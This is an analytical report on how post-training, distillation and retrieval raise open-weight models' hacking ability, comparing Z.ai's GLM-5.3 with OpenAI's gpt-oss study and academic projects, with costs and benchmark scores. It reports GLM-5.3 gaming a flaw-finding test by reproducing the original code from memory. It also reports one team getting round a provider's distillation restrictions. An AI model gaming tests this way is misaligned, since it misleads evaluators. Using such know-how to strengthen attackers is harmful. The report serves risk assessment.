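The documentation lists the Anthropic model as Mythos 5, but Z.ai's model card, the description published with the weights, lists the same scores under Fable 5 "with fallback". It is unclear which label is right.

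CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, so the 7.3-point rise means about 110 more tasks solved, far more than chance would normally produce. GLM-5.3 leads the Anthropic model by about 11 tasks, a gap that could easily disappear if someone ran the test again, so the two are practically level.

The ExploitGym counts depend on time limits that Z.ai adjusts for how fast each model usually produces text. It assumes 115 tokens (word fragments) a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, so GLM-5.3 can write almost three times as much in the same nominal two hours. The model card doesn't list a speed for GLM-5.2, so part of the jump from 29 to 105 may reflect speed. Speed can't explain much of it, though, because GLM-5.2 solved only ten more tasks when it had three times as long.

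Z.ai points out that GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 was larger on tests that go further towards a complete attack, and so was its remaining gap to the best closed models. Comparing the gains as ratios of percentage scores would be misleading, because a score of 77.2% cannot double. The gain is still larger on ExploitGym than on CyberGym when measured in odds, the number of successes per failure. The odds rose from about 3.4 to 5.5 on CyberGym, a factor of 1.6, and from about 0.047 to 0.176 on ExploitGym with six hours, a factor of 3.7.

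### How well the gain stands up to outside tests

Testers outside the companies have confirmed much of this. Japan's AI Safety Institute ran ExploitBench on both models and published the results on 30 October. GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37 points out of 16 (21.0%) and GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 (52.1%), according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). These scores are slightly below Z.ai's figures. A small shortfall is expected because the institute allowed one attempt per task, whereas Z.ai credited a task with everything the model achieved across three "revisions". CAISI took the best of three attempts and got about 9.8 points for GLM-5.3.

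In the Japanese results, GLM-5.3 gained its extra points by reaching the middle tier or above on 31 of the 41 flaws, compared with five for GLM-5.2. It reached the top tier on eight, compared with none for GLM-5.2, and on seven of those eight it ran code of its own choosing.

Z.ai also appears to have tested at least one rival fairly. Its ExploitBench score for Kimi K3 was 32.2%, close to the 32% that NIST, the American standards institute that houses CAISI, had reported in July.

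In the first Japanese run, however, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. On 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 never submitted anything to the grader, so any working exploits it wrote there earned nothing. The institute then changed three settings in the software that connects the model to the test. GLM-5.3's score rose almost fourteenfold, while GLM-5.2's barely changed. The institute could not establish which changes mattered. If the testers had stopped after the first run, they would have reported that Z.ai's further training had made the model worse.

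Something similar seems unlikely to have happened to OpenAI, because it trained gpt-oss in the same kind of terminal environment that it used for the tests, and the model did solve some challenges. But the Japanese institute's general warning applies to both companies: users of an open-weight model can freely change its tools and the information it is given, so a poor result in one set-up doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

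In the first run, GLM-5.2 earned at least some points on 37 of the 41 tasks, so it was plainly not refusing most of them. The later rise must therefore come mostly from added skill, a conclusion that is harder to draw from many studies that compare a model before and after training.

Some of this skill may come from memory, however. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which the model had to find flaws the testers had planted in open-source programs. Code that GLM-5.3 reproduced from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the company examined. A model that can reproduce the original program can compare it with the altered version, which is much easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar code. In some of the runs, though, the reproduced code only supported a conclusion the model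 had already reached.

This matters for CyberGym and ExploitBench because both use known flaws in public software. It matters less for the difference between the two GLM models, which share a base model and therefore the same initial training. GLM-5.3's post-training could still have included more of the code, or improved the model's use of what it had already memorized.

Irregular also ran 13 scenarios that require an attack with several dependent stages in a simulated network. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Pogorelec gives no score for GLM-5.2, so we can't tell how much of this result came from the additional training.

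### Whether the ability was "emergent"

Z.ai presents these results under the heading "Emergent Cyber Capability". AI researchers generally call an ability emergent when it appears without direct training for it, or suddenly as models grow. But Axios described deliberate training on cyber tasks.

Consistent with Axios's account, Z.ai writes in its documentation that it added data and environments for discovering vulnerabilities to its post-training. The company expected the model to get better at finding and reasoning about flaws, but says it was surprised by how quickly the ability continued to grow with more training, and that the model began to plan complete chains of exploitation. So Z.ai intended the improvement in finding flaws, and "emergent" can apply, at most, to the step from finding a flaw to exploiting it.

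Even that use of the word is hard to check, because Z.ai does not say how many security tasks it used in training or what the model had to do in them. If the model had to trigger a flaw to prove it was real, as in CyberGym, the training may already have covered the beginning of exploitation.

If Z.ai trained its model only to find flaws, and the ability to exploit them came as a side effect, a developer that wants to help software maintainers would find it difficult to build a model that is good at finding flaws but bad at attacks. If Z.ai also trained for exploitation, a more cautious developer might avoid some of the danger by leaving out the exploitation tasks.

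### More practice, and more varied practice

The most obvious difference between the two companies is the amount of training. OpenAI used 264 challenges. Z.ai has not published a total, but DoNews, a Chinese technology news site, reported at the launch that GLM-5.3's training had used tens of times as many environments for long tasks, more varied kinds of environment, and a very long period of post-training. According to Z.ai's documentation, the reinforcement-learning methods carried over from GLM-5.2, so the main change it discloses is in what the model was trained on and for how long.

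Long tasks are expensive to train on. In simple forms of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a batch of tasks and training waits for the results, so one attempt that runs for hours can delay everything else. The *GLM-5* technical report (2026) describes a system that runs the attempts and the training separately so that neither has to wait for the other. Without similar software, an attacker with a large budget might spend much of it on idle chips.

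The practice also differed in content. Many of Z.ai's environments had nothing to do with security, but trained the general skills that gpt-oss lacked. In one example, the model gets an engineer's working environment, including computing clusters and internal documents, and has to find out why a large training system is slow and speed it up without breaking it. Some tasks would take an experienced engineer several days.

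The further training also seems to have helped outside security. GLM-5.3's score rose from 4.6% to 28.3% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of complex tasks in a computer terminal, and from 46.2% to 66.9% on DeepSWE, a test of long software projects.

Better general skill could by itself produce much of the pattern in the cyber scores. Suppose a task requires n steps, each of which succeeds with probability q, and one failure ruins the attempt. The chance of completing the task is

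q^n.

If training raises q, the chance of success at each step, from 0.90 to 0.95, the success rate rises from about 73% to 86% on a three-step task and from about 12% to 36% on a twenty-step task. Developing an exploit takes more steps than causing a crash, so a model that became more reliable at each step would improve most at exploitation, even if it had learned nothing new about hacking. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, which reduces this effect.

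But security practice would also raise q on security tasks, and would give the same curve. Telling the two apart would require repeating Z.ai's training without the security environments, and Z.ai reports no such run. It also increased the number, variety and duration together, so its results can't show which mattered most. The results do make it unlikely that GLM-5.2 was near the limit of its base model, and DoNews's report suggests that GLM-5.3 may not be near it either.

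OpenAI imitated an outsider and started from a version of gpt-oss that had already been through most of its post-training, whereas Z.ai had built its base model itself. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, so it could have gone back to an earlier checkpoint and redone the post-training. The gain therefore shows how much room for improvement the base model had. Someone who downloaded the finished GLM-5.2 might have found it harder to achieve.

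### A stronger starting point

The models were about a year of progress apart. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained has about 120 billion parameters, while GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. GLM-5.2 was already capable at hacking before the additional training. CAISI put its cyber ability close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading closed model from February 2026, and AISI found it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had tested by then.

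Reinforcement learning can be more productive with a better starting model, because the model must sometimes succeed in order to learn. GLM-5.2 could already solve a few dozen ExploitGym tasks and make partial progress on most ExploitBench tasks. But gpt-oss failed every range, even the easy ones, so training it on similar networks would probably have achieved little.

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have the same base, so the starting model cannot explain the difference between them, but it could explain why Z.ai's training helped and OpenAI's did not. Training gpt-oss on Z.ai's environments, or GLM-5.2 on OpenAI's 264 challenges, would help test this. Neither company reports having tried it, so it is still unclear how much of the contrast comes from the model and how much from the training.

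Wallace and colleagues had already written that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach OpenAI's "High" level, and that developers would probably need new methods to keep releasing models safely.

### Tests with different room for improvement

The companies' measurements overlap very little. OpenAI counted the CTF challenges solved within twelve attempts and the cyber ranges completed. Z.ai used tests built around real flaws, and two of those tests did not exist when OpenAI did its work. ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress.

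The choice of test surely explains some of the difference between the headline results, since ExploitBench could show a modest improvement and OpenAI's ranges could not. But it doesn't explain all of it. Professional CTFs were hard but not impossible for gpt-oss, so there was plenty of room for improvement, yet the gain was small. GLM-5.3's improvement also goes beyond partial credit, since it went from none to eight in ExploitBench's top tier, and ExploitGym counts only completed tasks.

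How far GLM-5.3 appears to trail the closed models also depends on the test. It had caught up with them on CyberGym. It was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, but it scored where the leading closed models had been six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI had put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on its own tests. Because the two estimates come from different tests, they don't show that the gap grew, but a model can improve greatly on an earlier open model without getting much closer to the closed ones.

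OpenAI's study remains good evidence about gpt-oss as it was in August 2025, trained on a few hundred CTF challenges. It gives little support to a general rule that further training adds almost nothing to a model's hacking ability, and GLM-5.3 is a clear counterexample. Z.ai's result shows only what a large developer could do with its own base model. Because Z.ai did not disclose how much computing it used, it is unclear whether OpenAI's hypothetical attacker, with a few million dollars to spend, could have afforded the same training.

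## What academic teams have achieved and what it took

Since 2025, teams much smaller than OpenAI or Z.ai have also trained open-weight models to hack. They include university groups, a few researchers at Amazon and seven people working independently. Some needed only one specialised chip, and most raised their models' scores considerably. A team outside a frontier laboratory can therefore specialise a model, provided it has a good one to start from. All of these teams started from a model that somebody else had built.

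### Practising on old competitions

Old CTF challenges are good practice material, but few people maintain them after a competition ends. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) got 658 of them running again so that models could learn from real attempts. Two larger open-weight models solved 274 of the challenges, and the researchers kept 486 successful trajectories, which they used to fine-tune three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

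The same group also tried a method that needs no runnable challenges. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started from 6,188 players' written accounts of how they had solved challenges. One language model played the competitor and another made up the computer's replies. This produced 9,464 usable trajectories, although none of their commands ran on a real machine.

The group tested both sets of trained models on the same 323 challenges: 91 from a high-school competition, 192 from a university one and 40 from professional ones. The table gives the share solved at pass@1.

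| Size of starting model | Before training | After CTF-Dojo (486 real trajectories) | After Cyber-Zero (9,464 simulated trajectories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| 14 billion | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| 32 billion | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

The largest model solved about 71 challenges before training, 103 after training with CTF-Dojo, and 108 after training with Cyber-Zero. Half of the CTF-Dojo gain came from high-school challenges, most of which the model could already solve. In both studies, it solved seven of the 40 professional challenges, up from two. A rise this small could be luck, but the two smaller models also improved on the professional challenges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from 2024, solved 37.2% of the full set, more than any of the trained models.

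Neither study reports how many chips it used or for how long, but both left out the longest trajectories because computing power was limited.

When the researchers trained the 32-billion-parameter model on growing portions of the CTF-Dojo data, its score rose almost linearly, by 9.9 percentage points per 486 trajectories. That rate cannot last long, because it would give a perfect score with fewer than 4,000 trajectories. Training the same model on Cyber-Zero's 9,464 simulated trajectories raised its score only to 33.4%. Simulated trajectories may be less useful for training than real ones, but diminishing returns probably also explain much of the shortfall.

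### What $36 buys

Wei's figure of $36 for a much better hacking agent comes from an experiment at Princeton. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examines how much someone could improve an agent on a fixed budget of eight GPU-hours (eight hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip), with no help from experts or a stronger model. The agent used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and was tested on 36 high-school CTF challenges.

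The agent initially solved 58% of the challenges in one attempt. The best method raised this to more than 81%, roughly from 21 challenges to at least 29, a relative improvement of more than 40%.

That method involved no training. After each failure, the model revised its own instructions and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. The headline gain therefore comes from comparing a single attempt with many, so the $36 figure is weak evidence of how cheaply training improves a model.

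In the same study, the researchers also fine-tuned the model on 33 successful trajectories from its practice on 54 other challenges from the same competition. Collecting the trajectories, training and testing took 7.1 GPU-hours, or about $32 at the same rate. The trained model did better than the original on the test challenges at every number of attempts the researchers tried, which surprised them, given how few examples it had learned from. Training for longer made its answers less varied, so extra attempts helped less.

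Training also used up most of the budget. The remainder paid for about three attempts at each challenge, while the full budget would have paid for 33 with the untrained model. An attacker with $36 who can retry freely would apparently do better to spend it on attempts than on training. Training is more useful against a live system that locks the attacker out after a failure, but Wei and colleagues found smaller gains in that situation.

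### CyberFactory and Feyospace

The largest academic effort, *CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), used far more computing. Researchers from Beihang University in Beijing and three other organisations set out to publish a complete, repeatable method for training an open model in several security skills, including triggering known flaws, repairing them and answering questions about security. They fine-tuned a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, twelve times the size of the largest model in the CTF-Dojo study, on 256 GPUs. With one hour per task, the model's CyberGym score rose from 29.6% to 58.1%, which is about 430 more of the 1,507 tasks solved.

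They do not report how many trajectories they used or how long the training took. If their chips cost about $4.50 an hour, as Princeton's did, a day on 256 of them would cost around $28,000. Several weeks of training would fit within the seven-figure budget that OpenAI imagined for its attacker. These estimates leave out the engineers' pay and the computing needed to produce the examples.

The before-and-after comparison is fair in one important way, because both models had the same tools and time limit. The comparison with rival models is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues report 43.3% for GLM-5.2 and 51.7% for Kimi K2.7, another Chinese open-weight model, and conclude that their smaller model beat both. But Z.ai reported 77.2% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark. The one-hour limit and a different scaffold presumably account for most of the gap. If they lowered GLM-5.2's score that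 much, they may have lowered the untrained Qwen model's score too.

The trained model's score also depended on the scaffold, ranging from 45.6% to 58.1% according to how the software handled records of the model's work that were too long for it to read at once. Fine-tuning on trajectories can teach a model to use a particular set of tools as well as to hack, so the gain might be smaller with other tools. The same caution applies to CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero, where the training examples followed the format of the scaffold used in the tests.

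A team of seven independent researchers reported a slightly higher score in *Feyospace-v1* (2026). They collected 164,269 trajectories whose results a program had verified, and used them to fine-tune three models. The best solved 63.24% of CyberGym, which put it tenth on the benchmark's official leaderboard on 1 September 2026. On average, the three models improved by 23.76% on CyberGym and 10.49% on a pool of CTF challenges. A small team without a large institution behind it can evidently do this work, though the number of trajectories suggests that it took substantial time and money.

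### Whether the models had already seen the test

The teams took different precautions to keep test tasks out of their training data. Zhuo and colleagues excluded every competition that their tests drew on when they built Cyber-Zero, and removed three individual challenges from CTF-Dojo. *Mastermind* (2026) trained a model to plan its approach to CyberGym tasks, using 260 tasks for training and a separate 200 for its main results. The two sets share no tasks, but a flaw in one could come from the same program as a flaw in the other.

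CyberFactory is the hardest case because its training set may have included some of CyberGym's tasks. Many of its training tasks came from ARVO, a public collection of more than 6,100 reproducible flaws in open-source software, and from OSS-Fuzz, the Google bug-finding service on which ARVO is based. CyberGym's tasks come from the same two sources, with 1,368 from ARVO and the other 139 from OSS-Fuzz (Ding and Wu, 2026, *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*). Yang and colleagues report no check that their training set excluded these tasks.

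A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Let f be the share of test tasks that the model had practised on, s₁ its success rate on those, and s₀ its success rate on the rest. The overall score is

f·s₁ + (1 − f)·s₀.

Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the tasks overlapped and the model solved 90% of those. It would then need to solve only about 47% of the other tasks to reach 58.1% overall. If the untrained model scored 29.6% on the other tasks, as it did on the full test, the gain on them would be about 18 percentage points instead of 28.5. That would still be a large improvement, but a greater overlap would shrink it further.

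Some evidence suggests that the model did more than memorize answers. The share of attempts with five or more submissions fell from 10.4% to 2.0%, and the model checked its ideas more often before submitting them. A model that was recalling solutions might also submit fewer guesses, but it would have less reason to check its ideas more often. Repeating the test on flaws that became public after the training data was collected would be a much better way to tell whether the model had memorized answers.

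Ding and Wu found that in 22.4% of CyberGym's tasks, the description, the official repair or the supposedly repaired program did not properly match the intended flaw. They also examined a full run in which GLM-5.3 passed 85.3% of the tasks. In 89 of its 1,286 passes, the model appeared to have triggered a different flaw from the intended one, and in ten more the evidence was insufficient. Excluding those 99 passes lowers the score to 78.8%. This figure is provisional, because a language model made many of the judgements and nobody has independently validated them. An error of six or seven points would make it unwise to rank models with similar scores, but it could not produce a gain as large as CyberFactory's.

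### Carrying a skill from one test to another

The clearest warning about narrow training comes from a very small experiment at Eötvös Loránd University in Hungary. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning could improve a small model at security tasks. The researchers used a program to generate 5,000 cryptography puzzles and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the easier ones with a single chip. On their own test, the share of puzzles the model solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 10% to about 90%.

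On 120 challenges from picoCTF, the high-school competition, the gain was far smaller. Two versions of the trained model rose from about 7% to 18%, and a third version rose only to 8%. But 95 of the challenges came with files that the agent could not handle efficiently, so it could reasonably attempt only 25, or about 21% of the total. The two better versions' low scores may therefore be due more to the agent's tools than to what the model had learned.

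The gain on the team's own test may also be smaller than it looks. The starting score is 35% in the paper's introduction but 10% in its results. The score after training covers only the easy puzzles, so the 10% may come from a harder mix of puzzles. Some of the improvement was in basic working habits. Early in training, the model often wrote a suitable program and then invented an answer without running it.

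In the Cyber-Zero study, training on ordinary software work did not carry over to CTFs. Zhuo and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had fine-tuned to fix bugs. The larger one, with 32 billion parameters, solved 12.7% of the challenges, compared with 23.2% for a related model of the same size without that training. The smaller one solved none, apparently because it had become so specialised that it no longer followed instructions reliably. By contrast, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 improved at software projects and hacking together, but it is a far larger model, and Z.ai trained it for both with much more varied practice.

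*CyberForge* (2026) reports more mixed results. Its models learned from flaws that researchers had planted in programs and then took two tests. The first used C and C++ programs and resembled the training, while the second involved repairing programs in Python, JavaScript and Go. A 12-billion-parameter model improved on both, rising from 3.9% to as much as 12.8% on the repair test. A 31-billion-parameter model gained 6.7 points on the C and C++ test but only 0.2 on the repair test.

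CyberFactory's main results come from CyberGym alone. Yang and colleagues also trained their model to repair flaws and answer questions, but left a full evaluation of those skills for later. The CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero results extend to competitions that the models weren't trained on, but these are still CTFs. None of these three studies or the Princeton one used a cyber range, so they can't show whether training on separate exercises helps a model carry out an attack from beginning to end. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is discouraging, because the model was trained on CTFs and still failed every range.

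### How much the starting checkpoint contributes

CyberForge trained its models on a single chip, and its results show that a trained model's ability depends heavily on the model it started from. On the C and C++ test, training nearly doubled the 12-billion-parameter model's score, from 8.7% to 16.7% for the best version. The 31-billion-parameter model scored 58.0% before any of this training, more than six times the smaller model's untrained score.

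Models of the same size can also gain different amounts from the same training data. Cyber-Zero trained two generations of 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on the same 9,464 trajectories. The older model's score rose from 23.2% to 27.9%, and the newer one's rose from 22.0% to 33.4%. Their scores before training did not predict that the newer model would end up ahead. This supports Wei's objection to judging a model by its release-day score.

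A weak starting model also held back reinforcement learning in the Hungarian experiment. Muzsai and colleagues found in early trials that harder puzzles damaged training, because the model solved them so rarely that it converged on earning the small rewards for formatting its answers correctly.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that small models fine-tuned on security material consistently match or exceed much larger general ones. Its examples include xOffense, a 32-billion-parameter system that completed 72.72% of the tasks in one test of simulated break-ins, more than twice what the same model managed without fine-tuning. This advantage is real but short-lived, because general models keep improving. On CyberGym, the specialised models from August and September 2026 reached 58.1% and 63.24%, while GLM-5.3, a general model that anyone could download by the end of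 August, reached 85.3% in Ding and Wu's run. Ding and Wu allowed four hours per task instead of one, which probably explains some of GLM-5.3's lead over CyberFactory's model but is unlikely to explain all of it.

On this evidence, academic specialisation has given little extra capability to attackers who can run the largest open models. It has added more for those with modest equipment, since a 12- or 32-billion-parameter model runs on much cheaper hardware than the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.3. A team of similar size could also specialise GLM-5.3 itself, but CyberGym would be a poor measure of the result because GLM-5.3 already passes most of it.

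### Letting a program mark the work

All of these teams relied on automatic checks, which are especially important for a small team. A language model can produce thousands of attempts at a hacking task, most of them useless. Paying experts to sort them would cost far too much, but a program can do it for very little.

Suppose that a model succeeds in a share a of its attempts, and that the checker accepts every success but also lets through a share b of the failures. The share of bad examples among those the team keeps is

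(1 − a)b / [a + (1 − a)b].

If the model succeeds 10% of the time and there is no checker, 90% of the training examples are bad. A checker that wrongly accepts 1% of failures reduces that to about 8%. Even a model that usually fails can therefore supply good training material if someone pays for enough attempts.

A comparison of CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero suggests that executing commands on a real system can make up for some of the shortfall in training data, perhaps more so for larger models. CTF-Dojo used about a twentieth as many trajectories as Cyber-Zero and brought the largest model within 1.5 points of Cyber-Zero's result, but for the smallest model Cyber-Zero was better by 4.3 points. Cyber-Zero also checked that each trajectory ended with the correct flag, but a language model had invented the computer's responses, so a command that "worked" in an example might have failed on a real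 system. The two datasets also drew on different challenges, which may account for some of the difference in results.

Ding and Wu's audit shows that checkers make mistakes too. A team that builds its training set with the kind of test CyberGym uses will sometimes reward a model for triggering the wrong flaw. This matters less to an attacker, for whom any flaw may do, than to a maintainer who wants to know whether a particular report is genuine.

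The survey found that the strongest gains came from reinforcement learning on results that a program can check. This training is likely to be slower at improving skills such as staying unnoticed or picking the documents worth stealing, because success at those is harder to check with a program.

### Learning from stronger models

Many of the trajectories came from other models, often larger or more capable ones, so these projects are cases of distillation. Small teams therefore depend on large developers even when they do all the training themselves. Distillation also creates a problem for developers who sell access to closed models, because their customers can use the output to train competing models. Zhuo and colleagues used open-weight models to build CTF-Dojo and avoided models from OpenAI and Anthropic, citing restrictions on using them for distillation. The Feyospace team, by contrast,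 reports having got around a provider's restrictions, and lists access to strong teacher models among the main obstacles to its work.

A student can also do better than its teacher. CyberFactory's model was trained on examples from GLM-5.2 and beat it by 14.8 points under the same conditions. In the CTF-Dojo study, the largest trained model solved 31.9% of the challenges, while the better of its two teachers solved 30.3%. This is partly because the student is trained only on the teacher's successes. The teachers also had help that the trained models lacked during testing. Those in the CTF-Dojo study could read human players' accounts of some challenges, and GLM-5.2 had written guidance on how to analyse a flaw. A developer that wants to limit the spread of its model's abilities therefore can't assume that models trained on its outputs will be weaker.

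Distillation can also pass on a closed model's capabilities despite its provider's restrictions. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports a suggestion by the security company Graphistry that GLM-5.2 may be an "illegal distillation" of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The suggestion is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. If it is true, a team that used GLM-5.2 as its teacher could benefit from closed models without contacting their providers.

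Some of the gains did not require a stronger model. The Princeton model learned from its own 33 successes, and the Hungarian one learned from trial and error. CyberForge's 31-billion-parameter model rose from 58.0% to 64.7% on the C and C++ test after training on examples it had produced itself. Small teams could therefore still improve an open model even if a ban on distillation from closed models were perfectly enforced.

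Such a ban might still limit how widely the improvement applies. One version of CyberForge's 12-billion-parameter model learned from the larger open model, and another learned from a closed OpenAI model. On the C and C++ test, they scored nearly the same, at 16.0% and 16.7% respectively. On the repair test in other languages, the version that learned from the open model scored 6.1%, and the one that learned from the closed model scored 12.8%.

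## What retrieval adds to a model's hacking ability

Connecting a model to a store of documents usually costs far less than training it, but researchers disagree about whether it makes a model better at hacking. In one experiment, an agent's success rate rose from 66% to 90% when it had a document store. In another, an agent scored 42 points with its store and 57 without it.

Many of these experiments use closed models. They are still informative about open-weight ones, because retrieval works the same way in both.

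### Facts the model lacks

An agent can learn about flaws published after the model's training ended by searching the store for the name and version of a program it has come across. With a web browser, it can search the whole web in the same way. Either the store or the web could also return knowledge that a developer had filtered out of the training text.

The right document can make a model much better at exploiting known flaws. *xOffense* (Phung, Le and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 publicly known flaws (87%) when it had their official descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. However, the experimenters gave the model the descriptions, so it didn't have to find them.

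A description of a flaw also doesn't teach a model the surrounding code. *CVE-Factory* (2026) found that models were worse at repairing flaws disclosed after their release, mainly because they knew less about the code around them. One open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder, made its first successful edit at about step 10 on the newer flaws, compared with step 6 on the older ones. An attacker's model would presumably have similar trouble navigating new code.

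A model can sometimes complete a task involving a flaw newer than its training data without retrieving information about it. In *VulnBot*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested open-weight Llama models whose training data ended in December 2023 on two flaws from 2024. The models completed one of the two tasks without retrieval.

Retrieval could also give a small model reference knowledge that a larger one has learned, such as the syntax of a rarely used command. But a model that knows a technique may not recognise when it applies. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) found that models had a strong grasp of the technical knowledge behind CTFs but struggled to produce the right piece of it for a complicated challenge. A search program can supply that piece, but only if the query reflects what the challenge is really about.

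### Planning, persistence and judgement

AI agents often fail at attacks for reasons other than missing knowledge. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 failed attempts by five agents at penetration testing (attacking a system, normally with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses). They attributed 42% of the failures to missing tools or knowledge, including badly formed commands. In the other 58%, the agent had what it needed but forgot login details it had found earlier, committed too soon to one approach, kept exploring without acting, or failed to connect the stages of an attack.

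An agent can look up in a manual how to use a stolen password, but the manual has no record that the agent found one an hour ago. Some scaffolds let the agent retrieve its own notes, but this is a form of memory and adds no outside knowledge.

The proportion of each kind of failure depended on the length of the task. Better tools and documentation resolved 68% of failures on web challenges that took one to three steps, but 79% of failures persisted despite them on a simulated company network that took five to ten steps. Retrieval is therefore likely to help more with short exercises than with long intrusions.

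Agents also misjudge why a step failed. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) describes an agent whose network scan failed because it lacked the necessary permission. Instead of repeating the scan with permission, the agent switched to more complicated methods and took 26 steps to break in, while a system with a structured planner took three. The model almost certainly had knowledge of permissions already, so retrieving a document about them would have added little.

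The same study compared retrieval with the planner on 20 tasks, running each three times. Every method broke in at least once, so the comparison was mainly about cost, speed and consistency. Retrieval could make the agent more efficient, but the planner helped more.

Similar limits apply to small open-weight models. Probst, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, tested models on gaining administrator access from an ordinary user account. In earlier work, small models had succeeded at this task only 8–16% of the time. The researchers tried five techniques, including retrieval, in every combination. Techniques that made the model review its own work helped most. The main obstacle was finding the flaw rather than exploiting it.

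### A browser that gpt-oss seldom used

In OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to use a web browser while solving CTF challenges. Even after this training, the model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time. Browsing turned up information that helped it make progress only 4% of the time. These figures are approximate because another model made the classifications.

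If the 4% refers to all attempts, browsing could have raised the success rate by at most about four percentage points, even if every useful page turned a failure into a success. If it refers only to attempts in which the model browsed, the limit is about one point.

The browser did help the same model with biology, where Wallace and colleagues attribute most of its improvement to browsing and the removal of refusals. The difference probably arises because a written biology question often depends on a published fact, whereas a CTF challenge usually requires working through a program the player has never seen.

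OpenAI may also have reduced the benefit of browsing by blocking sites that carried solutions, since some of those sites probably held general guidance too. The result therefore applies to unfamiliar puzzles without published answers. A browser might help more against a well-documented flaw that a company has not yet fixed.

### Three comparisons with and without documents

Three other studies ran similar agents with and without outside documents. In *CRAKEN*, Shao, Xi and colleagues (2025) added retrieval to an existing agent and tested it with five models on 200 CTF challenges, keeping the tools and spending limit the same. They cleared the document store of all solutions to the competition that supplied the challenges.

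Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, instead took six agents that already had a store and removed it. All six agents used the same open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and attempted 22 web challenges, with harder challenges worth more points.

*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, June 2026) tested five agents on 50 web targets with publicly known flaws. The retrieval documents contained verified material on exploiting known flaws. If an agent failed to identify a target's flaw, the testers told the agent what it was before the exploitation stage began. All five agents used Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model.

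Both columns of the table list the results in the same order, so the first number without documents corresponds to the first number with documents.

| Study | Measure | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, five models | Challenges solved out of 200 | 38, 35, 21, 27, 6 | 42, 37, 23, 23, 4 |
| Peng and colleagues, six agents | Points | 84, 71, 90, 57, 61, 49 | 88, 77, 83, 42, 55, 48 |
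| Yu and colleagues, five agents | Targets exploited out of 50 | 33, 29, 29, 24, 27 | 45, 40, 37, 35, 31 |

In Shao and colleagues' study, the five models together solved 127 of a possible 1,000 challenges without retrieval and 129 with it. Three models improved slightly and two got worse. In Peng and colleagues' study, four of the six agents did better without their documents. But all five of Yu and colleagues' agents improved with retrieval, and their combined total rose from 142 targets to 188.

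Peng and colleagues read the agents' logs and found that, like gpt-oss, the agents seldom looked anything up. One completed searches in half of its 44 runs, usually just one per run. The agent that fell from 57 points to 42 completed a search in only nine runs.

Peng and colleagues blame much of that fall on example passwords in the store. The agent kept guessing passwords of the same type and got stuck at a simple login page, whereas without the examples it found the right username and password through its own testing. This explanation is plausible for some of the runs, but some of the fall may also be bad luck, because the 15 points equal about seven successful attempts and searches would have had to spoil most of the nine runs to account for all of it.

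The highest-scoring agent with a retrieval store gained four points from it, all from one challenge with a publicly known flaw. Its scaffold automatically tried the stored material on every page it found, so the material was used even if the model didn't search for it. The material also happened to fit this target.

### Gains on six practice machines

VulnBot and xOffense, two agents that use open-weight models, both did better with retrieval on the same six practice machines. Each score is the share of sub-tasks completed on a machine, where 1.00 means a complete break-in. Both studies report the best of five runs.

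With retrieval added, VulnBot running on a 405-billion-parameter Llama model improved notably on two of the six machines, and on one of them its score rose from 0.57 to 1.00. Kong and colleagues' chart of the retrieval results compares VulnBot with people operating GPT-4o or the same Llama model. It omits VulnBot's own runs without retrieval, so the 0.57 comes from a separate experiment. The retrieval module could also recall the agent's past tasks, which may account for some of the gain.

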